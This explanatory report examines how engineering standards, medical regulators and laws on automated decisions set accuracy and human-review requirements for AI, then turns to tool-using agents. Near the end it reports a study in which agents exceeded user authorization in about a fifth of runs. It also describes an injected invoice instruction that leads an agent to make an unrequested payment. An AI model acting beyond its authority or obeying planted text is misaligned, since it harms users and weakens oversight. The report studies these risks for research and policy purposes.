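IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, does set numbers. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of acceptable failure rates. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an automatic shut-off valve, the limit is on how often it fails when needed. For one that works continuously, the limit is on dangerous failures per hour. By the rule of three, this is how much failure-free testing it would take to show that a system meets each limit:

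| Safety integrity level | Failures when needed | Clean tests needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | 30 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | Fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
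| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Level 1 begins where the credit for an ordinary alarm and operator ends in layer-of-protection analysis, at one failure in ten.

The targets apply to a complete safety function, including its sensors and valves, which wear out at rates that engineers can estimate from experience. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails every time it encounters a situation that its developers handled wrongly. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes software development and testing techniques for each level, as ISO 26262 does.

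*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) warns that treating safety levels as failure rates oversimplifies the standards, but argues that AI designers still need a rough idea of how reliable their systems must be. A developer who has tested a shut-off model on 300 cases can see from the table that the evidence supports level 2 at best.

### Medical software: what will the doctor do with it?

Medical regulators use similar combinations. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework in 2014 for software that is a medical device in its own right. It combines the state of the patient with the significance of the information that the software provides, and category IV is the highest:

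| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information counts as treating or diagnosing if somebody will use it to act immediately or soon. It counts as driving clinical management if it guides the next step, such as which patients a doctor should see first. It counts as informing if it does not trigger action in the near term. A model that finds strokes in brain scans would be in category IV if its result led straight to treatment, category III if it moved the scan to the top of a radiologist's list, and category II if it added a note to the patient's history.

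The framework leaves each regulator to decide what evidence a category requires. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its related 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026.

### Models that help to test drugs

The FDA has proposed a comparable approach for models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a developer assesses a model's risk from the model's influence (how much it contributes to the decision compared with other evidence) and the decision's consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do).

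The draft's main example is a clinical trial of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts each participant's risk, and that prediction alone determines who stays in hospital for monitoring after a dose and who goes home. The model's influence is therefore high. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction with no doctor nearby. Together these make the model high-risk, so the developer needs correspondingly strong evidence that it works.

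In another example, a model checks whether a factory has filled medicine vials to the right level. The factory also measures a sample from each batch, so the model has less influence than if it were the only check.

If the evidence for a model is too weak, the developer can improve the model, collect more data, or reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence to the decision. In the drug trial, a doctor could examine each participant before anyone goes home. This would help only if the examination provided information the model didn't use. If the doctor only read the model's prediction and signed the discharge form, the model's influence would not actually be reduced.

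The FDA sets no error rate. Its guidance recommends stricter performance criteria for riskier models, and developers can discuss their plans with the agency early. The guidance is still a draft, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and would not be binding even when final. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development.

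### Advice that doctors can check for themselves

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts software that advises doctors from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain medical signals, must work with medical information, and must support health professionals rather than patients. The fourth condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

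FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's final guidance on these conditions, replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026. The conditions have not changed, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, but the agency now interprets them differently. Under the old guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third condition. The National Law Review reports that the FDA has removed most of the wording to this effect, though at least one passage still contains it. The agency now considers the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation under the fourth condition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the discussion of automation bias has also moved there.

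Urgency and automation bias fit logically under the fourth condition because both affect whether a doctor can check the advice. But the condition covers only whether the software lets doctors review its reasoning. Doctors may not review it, or may still be misled, like the trained physicians in Pakistan. Software could therefore meet all four conditions and avoid FDA review even if doctors catch few of its errors.

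Under MIL-STD-882E, a military developer gets little credit for an operator who must act at once, whereas a medical developer may need no FDA authorisation for software that doctors can check. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a doctor choosing between two blood-pressure drugs has more time than a driver with a pedestrian ahead. The FDA must also work within the law. Covington notes that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, accused the agency of adding conditions that the law did not contain and holding back useful products.

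Hospitals can ask for more evidence than the FDA does. Before buying an exempt product, a hospital could plant errors in a trial version and measure how many its own doctors catch.

### An eye test with a pass mark

Medical regulators sometimes judge a product against a specific number. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic then receive an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months.

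The main trial had two pass marks, set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5%. Among 819 patients with usable results, the system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The system met both pass marks, but because only 198 patients had more than mild disease, its true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 82%, which is below the pass mark.

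The trial was stronger than Utah's in one important way, because specialists judged the system's answers against more detailed images than the system had used. They could therefore find disease that the system's images didn't show. Utah's physicians mostly judged the AI's renewals from the information the AI had gathered.

Missing about one in eight patients with the disease can be acceptable, even for a system that works alone, because the disease usually progresses slowly. If 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and refer about 95 healthy people. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so a false positive leads to an unnecessary appointment. Nobody checks the people it clears, but they should have another test a year later. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, and a test at their usual clinic may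 find disease that would otherwise go unnoticed. The same sensitivity would be unacceptable for a disease that could kill within a week.

The FDA has since cleared rival systems, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. The agency's rule for this type of device requires developers to measure sensitivity and specificity but sets no minimum for either. The pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity therefore applied to one trial, not to autonomous diagnosis in general.

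### Can required accuracy follow from the risk class?

In *How accurate do you want it?*, Sternini, Ravizza and Cabitza (2020) proposed a more general rule that medical AI must be more accurate when its errors could do more harm. They divided conditions into four classes and picked an example of each: psoriasis (non-serious), knee osteoarthritis (serious), breast cancer (critical) and influenza outbreaks (a threat to public health). They then reviewed 59 papers to see whether researchers already demanded more accuracy for the more serious conditions.

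Contrary to the proposal, average accuracy fell as the stakes rose, from 86% for psoriasis to 77% for osteoarthritis and 76% for breast cancer. Sensitivity did follow the proposal, rising from 75% for psoriasis to 81% for osteoarthritis, 87% for breast cancer and 93% for influenza. Sternini and colleagues suggest that developers may have tried harder to avoid missing the more dangerous diseases. But only 14% of the psoriasis papers, 28% of the osteoarthritis papers, 29% of the breast cancer papers and none of the influenza papers stated in advance what accuracy was required.

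Sternini and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb called the "die-roll" threshold. Under it, diagnostic AI should be wrong no more than one time in six (about 17%), the chance that a die lands on a given side, so its accuracy should be at least about 83%. They based the threshold partly on the average accuracy of models whose developers had described the results in mildly positive terms, and they noted that doctors' diagnostic error rate is about 13–15%.

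The threshold is a poor guide to what is safe. It reflects what researchers were content to publish, and one psoriasis model was described in mildly positive terms even though it was right less than half the time. A single figure for all diseases also fails to link accuracy to risk. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because if 1% of women being screened have breast cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate but misses every case.

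The risk classes themselves don't account for coupling. They depend on the disease, so a breast cancer model gets the same class whether it makes the diagnosis alone or gives a radiologist a second opinion. At an error rate of 17%, a million decisions would lead to 1,700 harmful errors with the strong review and reversal in the earlier example, and 170,000 with neither safeguard.

### Should a standard require work or an error rate?

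Most of these schemes specify what work developers should do, but a developer can do all of it without learning how often the model is wrong. The truck's engineers could analyse every requirement and every line of code, pass the safety tests and still not know whether the model misses one pedestrian in a hundred or one in a million. MIL-STD-882E says the required work increases confidence in the software, but it does not estimate how much each additional analysis reduces failures.

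The traditional reason for avoiding error rates is also weaker for AI. A conventional control program's faults are few and hidden, so estimating how often it will fail may be hopeless. But a model that recognises pedestrians makes mistakes often enough to count, and engineers can measure its error rate by testing it on thousands of labelled images. A standard that doesn't require this measurement omits some of the best evidence available.

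The case for prescribing work is that testing alone cannot show that very rare failures are rare enough, as the hours needed for safety integrity level 4 illustrate. It is also hard to generalise from test results to other conditions. The Department of Defense (2025) warned in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that small changes in input can alter a model's output, that its behaviour depends on its training data in complex ways, and that developers change these systems quickly.

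Analysis can find problems that rarely come up in testing. An engineer who reads the truck's requirements may notice that nobody specified what the truck should do when mud covers the camera. A test on 30,000 clear images would never reveal this.

Numbers and prescribed work are most useful together. Suppose the army will accept at most one missed pedestrian in ten million encounters. Testing the whole truck to that standard would take 30 million encounters without a miss. If the camera model misses one person in 10,000 and a separate laser scanner misses one in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one in ten million, and 33,000 tests without a miss could support both figures. But the multiplication is valid only if the camera and the scanner fail independently, so engineers have to check the design for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or a splash of mud that covers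 both sensors.

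## How does the law treat a decision with a human in it?

Engineering standards give a person credit for what they could do to prevent an accident, but how laws on loans, jobs and benefits apply often depends on whether a person took part in the decision at all. Suppose two lenders use the same credit model, with the same error rate. One refuses low-scoring applicants automatically, and the other has an employee who reads the score and clicks "refuse". In the European Union, the first lender needs a special legal justification. The second may need one too, depending on what the employee actually does.

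### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this right as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

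An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. A national law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

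Human intervention under these exceptions can come after the decision, so it may help only the people who ask for it. American patients rarely appeal insurance denials, which suggests that few people are likely to ask.

The GDPR sets no maximum error rate, and a lender faces the same prohibition whether its model is very accurate or mediocre. A recital, which explains the regulation's purpose, does call for appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise the risk of errors.

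### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

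The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not do so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the scoring agency as well as the lender. This is awkward for the agency, because its legal duties depend partly on how closely its customers follow its scores.

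The CJEU considered what follows from an output in practice, which is close to what coupling means. But its ruling sets no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A high refusal rate also doesn't show whether an employee investigated the cases. If 95 of every 100 low-scoring applicants would default, a careful bank employee who investigated each case would refuse those 95 and approve the five who would repay. An employee who never opened a file would refuse all 100. Both would be refusing "almost all" low-scoring applicants.

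### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

Annex III of the EU's AI Act instead lists uses that are normally high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and the dispatch of emergency services. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a listed use is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. A provider therefore can't avoid the duties just by adding an approval step.

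There is an exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four kinds of task that can qualify, and the draft guidelines give examples on both sides of the line:

| Exempt task | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
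| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Replacing an official's assessment without proper human review |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommending how to decide the case |

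The law's treatment of a preparatory task depends on the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgement. If a system's output could change a completed assessment, "proper" review means that a person considers both the system's result and the evidence behind the original assessment.

A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their work performance or financial situation, can never use the exemption. Most credit scores are therefore high-risk even if a loan officer makes every decision. Providers also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the guidelines treat the parts as one system if their joint output influences a decision.

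A small difference in what the human decides can determine whether a tool is exempt. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) describes a tool that writes job descriptions. The tool may be exempt if a recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications, but not if the tool chooses the qualifications itself.

According to the same article, the Commission would exempt CV parsers, which extract information from job applications. A weakness of this exemption is that a parser's error can determine the outcome even though the parser recommends nothing. If a parser drops a nursing qualification from an applicant's record, a recruiter who reads only the record will reject a qualified nurse and have no way to notice the error. Under the draft guidelines, a system that meets one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of whether it still poses a significant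 risk.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give a definitive interpretation. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

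### What must the human overseer be able to do?

For high-risk systems, human oversight is compulsory. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
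- stop the system safely

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover much of what was missing in the failures described earlier. A reviewer with the authority to override an output is better placed than the Robodebt officer who could see that a debt was wrong but could not stop it. But neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak requirement, since physicians who had completed a course on evaluating AI critically still followed bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the law focuses on providers, it does not adequately address how design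 and context cause the bias. The deployer decides how many files a reviewer handles each day, and a provider's on-screen warning cannot change that.

Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to intervene, but the system's output doesn't show whether they can. Inspectors can see that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, which is poor evidence that the overseer would notice a mistake. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, suggests contracts in which the provider promises to pay if the system fails. Planting errors to see whether the overseer catches them is a more direct test, and a regulator could ask for the results without any change in contract law.

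The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check may add less than it seems to, because two people comparing the same photographs will probably make some of the same mistakes, just as the line-up in Detroit repeated the software's error.

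EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for two checks in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are the uses in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### How accurate is "appropriate"?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no general accuracy figure. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

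No single accuracy figure would suit every use, but a recruitment tool's declared accuracy can still help an employer estimate how many applicants the tool's errors will affect. The employer can combine it with the number of applications it receives and the share of errors its recruiters catch. The employer would need separate figures for how often the tool rejects qualified people and how often it accepts unqualified ones.

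Technical standards may make "appropriate" more precise. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported that the standards for accuracy and human oversight were still working drafts in early 2026 and were planned for completion in the last quarter of the year. Once the EU has formally published the references to the finished standards, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply. If the standards specify only how to measure accuracy, though, each provider will still have to choose an acceptable level.

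### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives its starting date as 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new dates are:

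| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to the law, the delay is partly due to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The law also simplifies registration for providers who claim the minor-task exemption, though they must still register.

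If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore buy a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without the new oversight and accuracy duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to all these systems.

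### Defining a real reviewer

Europe's data protection authorities addressed token human review in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Lawmakers have since put similar tests into binding rules.

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A company falls outside these rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the company must notify people in advance, explain its use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, it doesn't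 have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

An earlier California draft would also have covered technology that was a key factor in a human decision. The final version is narrower, so an employer whose recruiters meet the three conditions has none of these duties, even if the recruiters follow the software's ranking nearly every time.

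Britain has kept the distinction but reduced its consequences. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Since the Act's provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, organisations have been able to make most such decisions without one of the EU's three justifications, provided they inform people and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they judge whether human involvement is meaningful, and ministers can add more detailed rules.

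The UK regulator's earlier guidance on AI is more specific. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. This addresses the ambiguity in the SCHUFA case, because agreement alone does not determine whether a decision was solely automated, and the organisation has to produce evidence of the reviewers' work.

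### Insurance denials

Several American states require a clinician to take part when a health insurer refuses care. Under California's law, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically to improve its accuracy.

The law treats wrong approvals and wrong denials differently. An insurer can let software approve treatment because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong denial can leave a patient without care.

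Cigna's denials had a clinician's signature, so a signature is not enough by itself. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. That would rule out approving denials in batches without opening the files. The law does not set a minimum review time, so an inspector would still need records of how long the director spent on each case and what they read.

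### Grading duties by impact

Canada's federal government grades systems by the harm they could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so adding an official does not take a system outside the rules. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels:

| Level | Likely impact of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
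|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate, likely to be reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person |

Other requirements, such as peer review and approval by senior officials, become stricter at higher levels. The directive, which the government revised in 2025, is unusual in making reversibility part of the classification. Like the other rules, it sets no error rate. It relies most on human judgement at levels III and IV, where a missed error does the most damage, so departments most need to measure which errors their officials catch at those levels.

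American bank regulators took a similar approach in guidance they issued in 2011, telling banks to match the rigour of validation to each model's use, complexity and financial importance. A model that sets the terms of every mortgage would therefore need more testing than one that helps to plan branch opening hours. The regulators also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. They said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Most definitions of a real reviewer include competence and some form of influence, but leave out incentives. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason to agree with the model, even with full authority to overrule it.

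### Does the law reward a token reviewer?

A yes-or-no legal test for human involvement gives companies a reason to add the cheapest review that passes it. If a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, reviewing each for ten seconds takes about 280 hours, while reviewing each for three minutes takes 5,000. If both reviews free the lender from the same notices and appeals, it saves money by choosing the ten-second review, which catches almost nothing. Applicants could then be worse off than under full automation, because they lose the right to contest the decision and gain very little checking.

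Courts can limit this by looking at what the reviewer did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement was much more than symbolic. But the drivers had to go to court to get this result, and most people who receive an automated refusal never do so.

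Tests of a reviewer's authority, competence and information make token review harder to defend, but none directly measures whether review works. The Michigan investigators who checked fraud findings against averaged wages might have passed all three on paper. Lawmakers most often leave out the condition of time, though it is easy to record.

The law could also keep the duties in place whether or not a person takes part, as the AI Act and Canada's directive largely do. This removes the reward for adding a token reviewer, but it could also remove a reason to pay for a good one. The AI Act avoids this second problem by making oversight a separate duty. A more precise rule would reduce an organisation's duties only if it can show, from tests, what share of realistic planted errors its reviewers catch. A small business might find such testing expensive, so regulators could require it only where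 volumes are high or the harm could be severe.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* favours Ben Green's proposal to move from human to institutional oversight. An organisation would have to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and the plan would go through democratic review. This approach suits a welfare agency better than a private lender, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system rather than on the employee who handles its outputs.

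### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer's signature can also shift responsibility for an error onto the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

In the best-known recent example, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

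Vasquez was punished for a crash that watching the road would probably have prevented. But attention predictably declines when people watch a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had designed a job that depended on sustained attention. A reviewer with 18 seconds per file has a stronger excuse, because even full attention would not be enough to check the work in that time.

The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. That is the right starting point, since the deployer sets the workload and decides what information the overseer sees. But the Act does not stop an employer from disciplining an overseer who approved a mistake. Records of how long overseers spend on each decision and what share of errors they catch could also help show whether an overseer was careless or had a task that nobody could do well.

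Compensation is a separate problem. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, as Bauer notes. Its revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to prove that a defective product caused harm, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone denied a mortgage because of a faulty credit score.

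## What changes when the model can act for itself?

A credit model produces a score, and the lender decides separately what happens to people with low scores. An agent both makes the judgement and acts on it, and it may do this hundreds of times in one task. Its outputs can lead to action more directly at some steps than at others.

### From instruction to effect

An agent's developers give its model a list of tools, which are functions of outside software such as a database, a web browser or an email account. The model writes a request that names a tool and gives details such as a recipient and a message. Ordinary software called a harness carries out the request and returns the result. The model reads the result, chooses the next request, and continues until it stops or runs out of time. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI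 Agents* that the right time to check whether an action is allowed is when the model requests it, because until then the agent's plan is only text.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to find out why a customer paid twice and fix it. The agent looks up the order, searches the payment records, drafts an explanation, issues a refund and emails the customer. A mistaken search wastes a second, and the shop can correct a bad draft. A refund to the wrong person takes effort to recover, and nobody can recall the email. The model may have the same error rate on all five actions, but a single accuracy requirement for the whole task would be too strict for the search or too loose for the refund.

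The service that carries out an action often can't tell whether the user wanted it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the user only asked for a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

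### How do errors add up over a task?

Let q be the chance that one action is harmful, and n the number of actions in a task. If the actions are independent, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful action is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Actions in the task | Chance of harm if q is 0.1% | Chance of harm if q is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
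| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

An agent whose actions are each harmless 99.9% of the time would do some harm in about two out of five tasks that take 500 actions. To reduce that to one task in a hundred, the chance of harm per action would have to be about one in 50,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 150,000 harmless actions in a row, or 300 tasks.

Researchers use the same formula to measure success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that it gives the chance that at least one of several independent attempts at a task succeeds. Giving an agent more attempts raises both its chance of succeeding at least once and its chance of causing an accident.

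The formula can be badly wrong for real agents, because one misunderstanding can affect many actions. Suppose harmful actions always come in batches of 50. An agent with a q of 0.1% still averages one harmful action for every two tasks of 500 actions, but the harm falls in 1% of tasks instead of 39%, and each of those tasks has at least 50 harmful actions. However the actions depend on one another, the chance that a task includes any harm can't exceed n × q, which is 50% here. If a task's actions are either all harmful or all harmless, that chance is 0.1%.

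Agents can also correct their own mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a program may see a test fail and fix the fault before anyone uses the code. If it fixes 80% of its harmful mistakes in time, the 39% falls to about 10%. This works for edits and drafts, but if an agent notices a mistake in an email it has already sent, it can only send a correction.

Some actions are also more dangerous than others. If 490 of the 500 actions only read information and can do no harm, the chance of harm comes from the other ten, and at 0.1% each it is about 1%. Reducing the number of dangerous actions may be easier than making the model fifty times more reliable.

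Because of these complications, it is safer to measure how often whole tasks go wrong than to calculate it from single actions.

### Does an agent do the same thing twice?

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which matters for automation. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on 80 of 100 kinds of task and always fails on the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every kind. A company can identify the 20 kinds of task the first agent fails on and give them to people. The second agent might fail on any task, and it would succeed three times in a row on only about 51% of them.

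In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each task. On 199 tasks that involved operating office services or advising a simulated client, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.4% at least once but only 70.4% all three times, so a single trial could have given the wrong impression on about one task in eight. The researchers also made calls to the simulated services fail or slow down at random. When 60% of calls were affected, this model could usually still finish an office task at least once, but the gap between passing at least once and passing every time roughly doubled, from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

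Ye and colleagues also found that an agent's violations are easy to miss. Fixed rules applied to the records of its actions found 27 breaches of safety constraints. A language model that read the full transcripts, including every tool request, missed 12 of them.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models as agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The models were released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

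Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability score combines how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with changed conditions, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and very little on the research tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

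Many of the agents coped well with simulated technical faults but did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The result on faults is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding because the Princeton team used a fault rate of 20% and compared average accuracy, while Ye and colleagues went up to 60% and counted tasks that succeeded every time.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents with more autonomy should meet higher reliability requirements. An agent that unpredictably fails on one task in ten may still help a person who checks its work, but it is unfit to work alone.

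### How often do agents exceed their authority?

An agent can finish a task correctly and still do something its user never allowed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. From these they built 286 tasks in settings such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

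Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorized. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account. The test environment does not block forbidden actions, but every task can be finished without them. A simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

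The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority.

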